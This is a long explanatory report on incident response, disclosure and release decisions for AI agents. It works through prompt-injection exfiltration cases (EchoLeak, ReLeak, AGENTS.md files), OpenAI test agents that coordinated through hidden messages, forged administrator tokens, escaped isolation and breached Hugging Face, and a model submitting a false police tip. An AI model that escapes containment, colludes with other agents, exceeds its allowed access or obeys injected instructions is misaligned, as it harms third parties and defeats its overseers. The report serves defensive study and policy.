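Revoking a token helps only if the attacker can't make another. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents in a separate test run found signing-key material and token-forging code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of a shared software store. They used these to create a new administrator token and got back in. Because they could create new credentials whenever they wanted, they didn't need a hidden program on the server. The mail agent's team therefore replaces the key that signs its tokens and searches shared storage for anything the agent left behind.

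Cutting off one machine may not be enough either. According to ExecutiveGov's account of the NIST workshop, an agent with access to several connected services may carry on through the others. Participants called for containment based on what the agent is authorized to do. For the mail agent, that means blocking its identity at the mail server, the web gateway, the file store and the calendar, wherever the harness is running.

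Clearing an agent's memory is easy to overlook because ordinary incident response has no equivalent step. The security firm Varonis found that a web page could plant instructions in the permanent memory of Microsoft's Copilot assistant when a user asked it to summarize the page. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, the instructions remained after passwords were changed, sessions revoked and devices re-enrolled. Those are the usual steps for a stolen account, so a security team that took only those steps would have left the attacker's instructions in place.

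The mail agent's harness recorded what the agent had read before it saved each note, so the team can find every note that followed the suspicious emails. Without those records, the team would have to set aside every note saved since the earliest possible attack. The team also has to check for copies, because the agent may have repeated a poisoned note in a newer one. It then moves the emails to where the agents can't read them, because the next summary could otherwise create the note again.

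Rolling back is no use here. The weakness has existed since launch, and no earlier version is free of it.

### Closing one leak and leaving the others

A fix can fail because it blocks only the reported attack route. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email and files, has had this problem repeatedly.

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs described EchoLeak, an attack in which a planted email made Copilot put private data into the web address of an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that Microsoft responded with a rule that limits where the browser may load images from. The rule did not cover other software that opens web addresses.

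In 2026, Varonis reported a flaw called SearchLeak, which attackers could exploit if a user clicked a malicious link. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the attack bypassed the browser rule by having Microsoft's Bing search engine fetch the image. Microsoft fixed this flaw as well.

On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more leaks under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes them. All three start with an email that the victim doesn't have to open, and each gets the data out in a different way:

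- Copilot puts the data in an image address, and Bing fetches it.
- Copilot creates a document that contains such an address, and a Microsoft background service opens it.
- Copilot runs code that gets round the network limits of its sandbox and sends the data directly.

Each route worked independently, so closing one would have left the other two open. Microsoft patched the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the document flaw on 11 November and the Bing flaw on 15 November. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took between 87 and 109 days to fix the Bing flaw. Infosecurity Magazine describes Microsoft's reaction as prompt, but that seems generous given that the leak needs no click. Cato knew of no attacks on customers.

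The underlying weakness also remained between EchoLeak and ReLeak. Copilot refused a direct instruction but obeyed it when the researchers presented it as a routine business requirement. Microsoft may never be able to fix that completely, so it is more important to block the routes by which data can leave. Cato, which sells security products, complains that there has been too little progress since EchoLeak. The browser rule did work on browsers, but data could still leave from Microsoft's own servers, which the rule didn't cover.

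The mail agent's team has to avoid the same mistake. Its first idea for a fix is to let the agent open only addresses that its search tool has returned, rather than addresses it writes itself. But the inventory lists two other programs that open links on the company's side, one that previews links in drafts and one that scans attachments for malware. If the agent puts the attacker's address in a draft, the preview program will open it and leak the data, even while the agent's own web access is off.

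The team therefore applies the new rule at the network gateway, to every program that handles the agent's output. It also changes the harness so that the agent can't turn text from outside mail into a permanent note without the user's approval. The gateway rule stops the leak even if an injection succeeds, and the memory change makes a successful injection less likely to last beyond one session.

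### Restarting after a repair

A team that restarts too early can turn a contained problem into a much bigger one. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face after a repair that seemed to have worked. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. They had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory.

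| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving messages for one another in Artifactory. An internal team notices an agent using the messages, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports network scanning. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the messages, but on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have administrator access to Artifactory, and take it offline |
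| 6 July | A rebuilt Artifactory goes into service without the shared credential and with the vulnerable routes blocked |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to leave messages, and some reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and link its agents to the breach |

By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

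The repair of 5 and 6 July removed the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, and OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. But the agents still had reasons to look for a way out. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and the main model's training had made it very persistent. When the agents started again, they put messages in folder names, which required only the permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board or grasp its importance at the time, although responders had found it on 27 June.

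Replaying the old attack before the restart would probably not have exposed the problem, since the rebuilt system blocked that attack and the agents used another. OpenAI would have needed something closer to an adaptive test. It could have given the same agents the same kind of impossible task in a copy of the rebuilt system with no route to the real internet, and watched whether they found another way out.

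The response after 20 July was far more thorough. In the first few hours, responders disabled 311 message repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Within days, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed Artifactory from the research environment, and stopped all training and use of the main model. It confirmed the link to Hugging Face by comparing evidence. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

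OpenAI has since set time limits for its responders, who are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from its monitors is false. On 27 June, the default was to continue, and the test went on because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but OpenAI made the comparison already knowing what to look for. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's repairs, which were outside the agreed scope of their investigation.

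The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations to cover, among other questions, whether training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner.

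The mail agent's team has a much smaller problem, and its restart takes four days:

1. An engineer repeats the 70 replays that produced 11 leaks, along with variants in other wording and other languages. None leaks.
2. She tests each exit without relying on the model. A script asks the agent's web tool, the preview program and the malware scanner to open a forbidden address, and the gateway has to refuse all three.
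3. She switches the gateway rule off in the fake office and replays the attack once more, to check that the monitor now raises an alert. If the rule ever fails, somebody should find out before another researcher writes in.
4. The attacking program runs for two nights against the repaired version, free to look for other ways out.
5. The head of security signs a short note that describes the repair, the 50 days without logs and the remaining risk. The agent then returns to 50 volunteers, and a week later to everyone.

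### What the ten federal practices add

Teams usually consult SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, to check whether they have forgotten something. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes the third revision, from 2025. The revision covers cybersecurity incidents and is meant for every incident response team. It builds on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and treats incident response as part of an organisation's whole security strategy.

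On 16 October 2026, NIST and its two partner agencies published practices that build on that guide and explain what changes when the AI system itself causes the problem.

| Stage | The ten practices | What is new for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Use infrastructure once and discard it; limit how agents communicate; expect them to find and exploit mistakes in the setup |
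| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Securing the monitors | Watch reasoning as well as actions; set decoys for escaped agents; assume that a model's output may attack the monitor reading it |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep model weights, training checkpoints and refused tool calls; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment before restart | Replay the incident against the new controls; avoid training the model to repeat or hide it |
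| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Explain the uninstructed actions as well as the damage; share near-misses |

The recovery practice would have helped OpenAI most in early July. Under this practice, organisations should rebuild from verified copies, check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and show that the stronger controls would have caught the incident. It also includes what the agencies call "training-safe recovery", which means choosing a repair that doesn't make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer penalises a model every time a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better.

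Pausing similar agents also departs from ordinary practice. A company that finds one hacked laptop doesn't usually switch off every laptop of the same make. But copies of a model share the same tendencies, so if one has tried to leave its test environment, others with similar tasks may do the same.

The practices are a useful checklist for the mail agent, but not a complete guide. The leak came from a prompt injection, so it isn't a control incident, and SP 800-61 remains the main reference. The company can't preserve weights or checkpoints, because only the model's provider has them. The advice on evidence, similar agents and verified restarts applies equally well to a hijacked agent.

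Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices are indeed mostly instructions for the organisation running the agents. In July, the victim, Hugging Face, published news of its breach on the 16th, three days before the alert from OpenAI, which was running the agents. A company that is attacked has to rely on its own logs and on SP 800-61, and it may not know that the intruder is an AI agent.

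NIST plans to fill some of these gaps by updating SP 800-61, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It is considering adding one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It will also look at its guidance on logs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists incident response for adaptive systems among the field's open problems.

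Until the update appears, an ordinary deployer may get more practical help from *AI Incident Response* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI. It follows the third revision of SP 800-61 and has a section on how duties are divided between the provider of an AI system and its customer. The federal practices cover that division in less detail because they are mainly for organisations that train or test their own agents.

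The division matters most to a company that depends on someone else's model. To replay the attack, the mail agent's engineer needed the exact model version from the week of the test, and she could not have replayed it if the provider had already withdrawn that version. The contract should therefore specify how long the provider keeps old versions available for investigations, which of its records it will preserve on request, and whom the company can call at night.

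## Who is told about a vulnerability or incident, and when

Now that the mail agent is back in service, the head of security has to decide whom to tell about the leak. The finance employee whose mail went to an unknown server clearly has to know. What to tell everyone else is less obvious, because the company has closed the leak on its own systems, nobody has to install anything, and the log search found nothing suspicious in the other mailboxes. Providers of hosted agents face the same choice whenever they repair a flaw on their servers, and some tell their users nothing.

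### The case for a silent repair

If a program on the user's own computer has a flaw, the user stays exposed until they install an update, so the vendor has to tell them about the flaw. The provider of a hosted agent can fix every copy at once, so by the time a notice arrives, the danger is over and the user has nothing to install.

Providers that constantly attack their own agents to test them find too many weaknesses to tell users about each one. Users would soon ignore the messages, much as people accept approval prompts without reading them. Publishing details can also help attackers, because a reworded prompt injection often works even after a fix, as it did against Microsoft's Copilot.

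The flaws that the security firm NebuSec published in November 2026 in Muse, Meta's personal assistant, are a good example for this side. Muse runs in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) for each user in Meta's cloud. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes how the attack worked:

1. Muse exports a malicious web page as a document, and the page runs the attacker's code through Muse's built-in browser.
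2. A weakness in Sentinel, the service that monitors outgoing traffic, lets that code send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. The attacker can also change them.
3. Flaws in the Linux kernel give the attacker control of the whole virtual machine, including login credentials that Meta keeps away from the agent.

Meta fixed all of this on its servers before NebuSec published. The researchers attacked only a test setup and did not reach any other user's machine, and TechRadar found no reports of real attacks. So a notice to every Muse user would have described a vulnerability that was already fixed and worried many people about a theft that probably never happened.

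### The case for telling users

The argument for silence depends heavily on there being "no sign of use", which is reassuring only if somebody has searched the logs and the logs would have shown an attack. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reports in *ثغرة خطيرة في مساعد ميتا ميوز* that Meta has not publicly confirmed the repairs or said whether anyone's data was accessed before they were made. Even a search might have missed an attack, because an attacker who got past Sentinel might not appear in Sentinel's records.

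A rough calculation shows how much a search is worth. Let $u$ be the chance, before anyone looks, that an attacker used the flaw against a particular user. Suppose the logs cover a share $c$ of the exposed period, and a search would spot a share $s$ of the attacks recorded in them. If attacks are equally likely on every day, the chance that the user was attacked despite a clean search is

$$\frac{u(1-cs)}{1-ucs}.$$

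The mail agent's logs cover 90 of its 140 days, so $c$ is about 0.64. If $u$ is 5% and the search spots 80% of recorded attacks, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 2.5%, or about 50 people in a company with 2,000 mailboxes. Complete logs would have lowered it to about 1%.

Users can also take steps that the provider can't. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service that their keys for other companies' AI models had leaked. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, puts the share affected at 1.4%. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the account holder can cancel a key, through the company that issued it, so if OpenCode had fixed the leak without telling users, the thieves would still have had working keys.

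The same applies to Muse. The repair would not have invalidated any user credentials stolen before it. If somebody had altered Muse's memories, only the user could tell that a remembered preference or account number was wrong.

Providers also have a commercial reason to judge their own flaws leniently. Meta gave an earlier Muse flaw its second-highest severity rating, then lowered the rating, saying it had miscategorised the flaw. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* traces the story to an internal report obtained by The Information. The lower rating may well have been right, since the attack worked only if the user clicked "allow" on a security warning. But without the leaked report, outsiders could not have questioned the change.

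If a repair leaves nothing for users to do, and the provider has searched complete logs, a line in a monthly list of repaired flaws should be enough. This also addresses the concern about too many messages. Users need an individual notice if the flaw exposed something only they can check or replace, or if the logs can't rule out an attack. Public information about Muse suggests that its users should have received one. The mail agent's staff should get one too, because of the 50 days without logs.

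### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers and vendors already use a routine called coordinated disclosure to decide when to publish a flaw. The researcher reports the flaw privately, the vendor confirms and repairs it, and the two agree on a publication date. To give the vendor time for the repair and a reason to finish it promptly, many researchers set a limit of about 90 days, after which they publish even if the vendor has done nothing.

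When the flaw is made public, it usually gets a CVE identifier and an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Organisations authorised by the CVE programme, many of them vendors, assign the identifiers. An entry typically names the product, describes the flaw and lists the affected versions, so a company can check it against its inventory and see which machines to update.

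The company behind the mail agent receives these reports, so it needs a written policy that tells researchers what they may do. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) recommends that the policy define authorised testing, prohibited conduct, reporting channels, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and disclosure timelines. The mail agent's researcher had one employee's consent, but her server received lines from other people's messages. An existing policy would have told her whether to use a test mailbox. Without one, the company might be tempted to threaten her, and the next researcher might then not report a vulnerability.

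Publishing a flaw in installed software also notifies users, who learn about the flaw and the update together. Users of a hosted agent have no update to install, so the vendor loses its most pressing reason to publish. The CVE catalogue still accepts flaws in hosted services. Since 2024, Microsoft has issued identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud products even when customers don't need to do anything, and EchoLeak received one, CVE-2025-32711. This precedent is useful because buyers can look up how often a service has needed serious repairs, but users cannot tell from an identifier whether their own data was at risk.

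The catalogue is poorly suited to attacks that work only sometimes, because an entry marks a version as affected or unaffected and has no field for a success rate. A vendor may try an attack twice, see it fail and close the report in good faith. The mail agent's team could have done the same if it had stopped after ten replays.

Attacks on agents may also lack a clear range of affected versions. In an attack called Friendly Fire, the AI Now Institute hid a malicious program in an open-source library and added a note to its README file recommending a "security" script. Coding agents asked to check the library ran the script, which started the program. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) reports that the same files worked unchanged on four models from two companies. The researchers list the versions they tested, but these don't form a range that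 ends with a fixed release. They advise users to change how they work instead of waiting for a patch. An entry for such an attack would be more useful if it gave the model, agent software, approval mode and success rate instead of a version range.

### An attack with nothing to patch

Unlike the Muse flaws, which had a complete fix and no known victims, the AGENTS.md attack has no fix, and somebody had already tried it on a real computer.

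AGENTS.md is a text file in which developers leave instructions for coding agents. The security firm Forever Security found a malicious one in a customer's Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without asking. It contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a harmful package, and Forever's software blocked the installation. Operating systems warn people before they run a downloaded program, but they don't do this for text files.

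Forever then reproduced the attack. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that when Codex was opened in the Downloads folder and given any task, it followed the planted instructions in more than 90% of attempts. It also changed its own settings for the whole computer, so every later session ran the attacker's command. The researchers had to write a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code, which presented the attacker's server as a company gateway. Claude Code followed that file about half the time and sent the user's login token to the server.

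The researchers say "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch," because an agent that obeys the instructions file in its folder is working as designed. The vendors could presumably make the attack harder, for instance by having agents ignore instruction files in Downloads. But today users have to protect themselves, so they need to know not to start an agent in Downloads, to read any instruction file they didn't write, and to check the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers. Anyone who finds a planted file should replace their login token. This advice would help many people, since about half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in Downloads.

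Forever sells software that monitors agents, and it gains from publicity. Its test results still deserve attention because its advice is free to follow and other researchers have found similar weaknesses. NVIDIA's red team had earlier shown that a malicious code library could write an AGENTS.md file and take over Codex. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, OpenAI acknowledged that report but concluded that the attack added no significant risk, because a malicious library can already run code. That reasoning is fair for a malicious library, but it doesn't cover Forever's case, in which the attacker starts with only a text file.

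Vendors and researchers disagree most often about behaviour that the vendor calls intended. Forever also tested the browsers built into five coding assistants and found that in three of them, opening one file from a malicious project could expose the rest of the disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined its reports because users see a prompt asking whether they trust the project folder. The researcher Gal Weizman replied that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" because an assistant is unusable in an untrusted folder.

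The vendors' responses were uneven in other ways:

| Product | Forever's report | Response by 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 23 July | Anthropic declined it, but accepted a report that Noma Security filed a day later |
| Codex | 27 July | No reply and no fix |
| VS Code | Date not given | Microsoft declined it; no fix |
| Cursor | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October, without a reply |

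Help Net Security published *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) 94 days after the report to OpenAI, slightly longer than the usual disclosure limit. Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but here it also warned developers not to click on files in projects from strangers. If a vendor says a behavior is intended and won't be fixed, the researcher has little reason to keep it from users.

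The CVE programme's rules offer a way to settle some of these disputes, because they define a vulnerability partly by whether it lets somebody violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A person who clicks "Trust" on a project folder probably agrees to let the assistant run the project's code, but almost certainly doesn't expect a web page in that folder to read the keys in their home folder. A vendor that disagrees should say so in its documentation, where buyers can see it.

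### Months before the affected organisation heard

In 2026, AI developers also had to notify organisations that had never used their agents. These organisations depend completely on the notice because they have no contract or account with the developer and often don't know that an agent has visited.

The best-documented delay followed OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending when it hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, 19 June in Australia.

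In a smaller incident on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

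| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Police tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 18 June | 18 July |
| Developer found it | By 12 August, up to 55 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| Developer told the organisation | 10 September, 29 days later | 7 October, 9 days later |
| Total | 84 days | 81 days |

The total delays are almost equal but have different causes. Anthropic took a long time to find the tip, then told the police fairly quickly. About a third of OpenAI's delay came after its security team had documented the breach. *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (Hindustan Times, 2026) confirms the Philadelphia dates from the police statement, in which the police call the delay unacceptable.

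OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Waiting lowers the risk of misdirecting investigators with the wrong server or date, but the agent had got in through a weakness in the portal itself, which anyone else who found it could have used. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the weakness only on 15 September. For a month, OpenAI knew how to break into a government server that its owner believed to be secure.

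The way OpenAI sent the notice added to the delay. It emailed a public inbox meant for tips about security flaws, under the heading of a "security vulnerability", at 2:42 in the morning. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. The government caused some of that delay, but a phone call to the agency's head of security, or to the Australian Signals Directorate, would probably have avoided much of it.

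The email's content was better than its delivery. It explained how the model had got in, which files the model had read, and that the model had created a small test file. It also offered evidence and reported no sign that the model had reached patient records. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and support mandatory reporting of breaches.

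Parnes puts the delay at about four months for Google, whose Gemini models breached outside systems during tests. That figure comes from an opinion article by a security company executive, so it is weaker evidence than the Australian documents.

Another Anthropic case shows that a search can miss an incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a security test in January 2026. Anthropic's first review, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three other breaches, which the company published on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review missed the January breach because it left out a separate batch of transcripts, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic disclosed that breach in September, after searching 481 million transcripts.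 The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company says it has notified all affected parties.

### What the law requires

The table lists five laws that could apply after an agent fails. None of them was written with prompt injection mainly in mind.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who must hear | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
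| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | National response team and the EU cyber security agency, ENISA; also affected users | Authorities: warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72. Users: no fixed number of hours | 11 September 2026 |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | A breach of personal data | Data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely; the people concerned if the risk is high | Authority: 72 hours where feasible. People: without undue delay | 25 May 2018 |
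| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
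| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest towards giving users a right to know. After learning of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, a manufacturer must inform the affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them what they can do about it. If the manufacturer doesn't inform them in time, the national response team may. The duty also covers products already on the market.

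The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", such as installed software. It covers the maker's servers only if the product needs them to perform one of its functions. The Act is therefore likely to cover an agent with a phone or desktop app, including its servers, but probably not an agent that people use only through a website. Many cloud services instead fall under another EU law, the NIS2 directive, which leaves more room for judgement about when to tell customers.

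The other limit is that the flaw must have been exploited, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration doesn't count, so the Muse flaws would not have required a notice to users even if the Act covers Muse. The AGENTS.md file did come from a real attacker, but the vendor has no vulnerability to report if it is right that Codex was working as designed.

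For the mail agent, the GDPR matters most. If the company has staff or customers in the EU, it has to report the breach within 72 hours because it decides how the agent uses their data, and its suppliers have to tell it about breaches on their side. The 72 hours may begin earlier than the head of security expects. The researcher's record already contained other people's mail, so a careful company would count from the day it saw that record, which was before its own search found the finance leak. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches.

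The AI Act would rarely apply to an agent that summarises mail. It might apply to the recruitment department's copy if that copy filters job applications, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed the high-risk rules it depends on. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

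The two state laws apply to developers of the largest models and set a high threshold for incidents. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes, for example, loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The mail leak falls far short of this definition, and the Medicare breach, which injured nobody, probably doesn't meet it either.

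No law in the table clearly requires a developer to tell an outside organisation that the developer's agent has broken into its systems. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 do include this notification, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they also call for public details as early as feasible. Australia may go further, since its government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027.

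Even a strict deadline would remove only part of the delay, because these deadlines generally run from when an organisation learns of an incident. A 72-hour limit would have shortened OpenAI's 84 days by 26 and Anthropic's 81 days by 6. The rest of the time passed before anyone had looked for an incident. Such a deadline may even discourage companies from searching their logs, since finding an incident starts the deadline. A duty to report would therefore work better alongside a duty to keep logs and search them at set intervals.

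### What the mail agent's users should read

The company sends two messages. On the day it switches off web access, every user gets two sentences saying that the mail agent has a security fault, that web searches are off, and that more will follow within a week. The full notice goes out once the log search is done. An illustrative version, with dates that match the 140 days of service, might read:

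> From 1 May to 18 September, an email from outside the company could make the mail agent copy parts of your messages to a stranger's web server, even if you did not open that email. Your summary would have looked normal. The agent could read everything in your mailbox, including attachments and old messages, but it had no access to your other files. In our records, which begin on 20 June, we found leaks from two mailboxes and have spoken to both owners. We found none from yours. We have no records from 1 May to 19 June, so we cannot rule out a leak in that period. We switched off the agent's web access on 18 September. We have since blocked this route for every program that handles the agent's output, and the agent now needs your approval before it saves a lasting note from outside mail. Please replace any password or access key that was in your mailbox before 20 June. Please also check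 the agent's list of notes and tell us about any you don't recognise, but don't delete them. If a supplier writes to change its bank details, please call the number you already had. You can send questions to the security desk, which will post an update on 2 October.

A company will most want to soften the paragraph about records. It could write "We have found no evidence of misuse," which would be true for most staff and sound better, but someone whose password was in an old email might then not change it.

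The advice has to match what the agent could reach. Telling everyone to change their mail password would be useless here, because the attack never involved it. The notice leaves out the wording of the planted email, which staff don't need and an attacker could reuse. The company sends that wording privately to the suppliers of the model and the harness on the first day, because their other customers may be vulnerable to the same message.

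The finance employee gets a phone call, then the exact text that left his mailbox, the time it left, and the address of the server that received it. He may recognise the server as a supplier's invoicing system, which the company could not determine from its log search. If he doesn't, he is the best person to identify the customers the leaked lines concern, and the company then has to consider whether to notify them too.

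## Whether release bars hold under pressure, and who checks them

Suppose a new version of the mail agent leaks one document in 300 trials, four days before the chief executive is due to show the agent to the company's largest customer. The release gate permits no leaks, but the head of security can sign a 30-day exception, and the chief executive sets the head of security's budget. Somebody may also suggest rerunning the test suite in the hope of a clean result. Under the team's rules, a clean rerun doesn't cancel a confirmed leak, but the company wrote those rules and can change them.

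Leaving the release decision with the company has advantages. Its staff see the failed trial the same night, know what the agent is for, and can stop the launch without asking anyone. An outside auditor might need weeks to learn the same things, and a regulator might never hear of the leak. But auditors lose little if the launch is delayed, provided the company can't choose what they see or drop them when they object. The argument for legal requirements is that a company can abandon both its own rules and its auditors when they become expensive.

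Few deployers publish their release decisions, so the evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of their 2026 decisions concerned hacking ability and behaviour during training, not prompt injection, but a lot of money depended on those decisions.

### What the two developers stopped

| Decision in 2026 | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments for about a month | It was producing environments faster than it could check them | It flagged over 10% of them and reinstated them only once fixed |
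| August: OpenAI stops Astra work that misses new security requirements | It could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | The largest training run restarted on 28 August |
| August: Anthropic reports pausing high-risk training environments for several weeks | Its models had reached real systems during tests | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
| September: OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced hacking features to selected testers | Astra met the Critical threshold | Astra's general release, then a cheaper Critical model in October |
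| September: OpenAI stops training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days | A model in training got past the network isolation | A new control that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds |
| September: OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | It missed requirements on staying within its task | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

In every case the company itself decided. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

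According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the framework's Critical threshold for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out Astra meeting this threshold and was pausing internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements.

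OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company meant to release next, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. These measures were expensive and no regulator had ordered them, so they are good evidence that a company will sometimes pause development voluntarily.

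But OpenAI also controlled how the pause ended. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that the framework calls for further development to halt until safeguards that meet a Critical standard have been specified. OpenAI writes that specification. It restarted the large run four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical. It said that its new safety and security requirements were in place by then, which may be true, but nobody outside the company could have objected.

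The August pauses also came a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach, so it is hard to tell whether the release bar or the bad publicity prompted them. In a remark quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave another reason, which was that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did things their developers didn't intend.

Anthropic's earlier decisions are better evidence on this point because they came before its models had caused a public incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview in February, after the model had started gaming its rewards. The freeze followed in April, and Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back,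 and most had met them by early summer.

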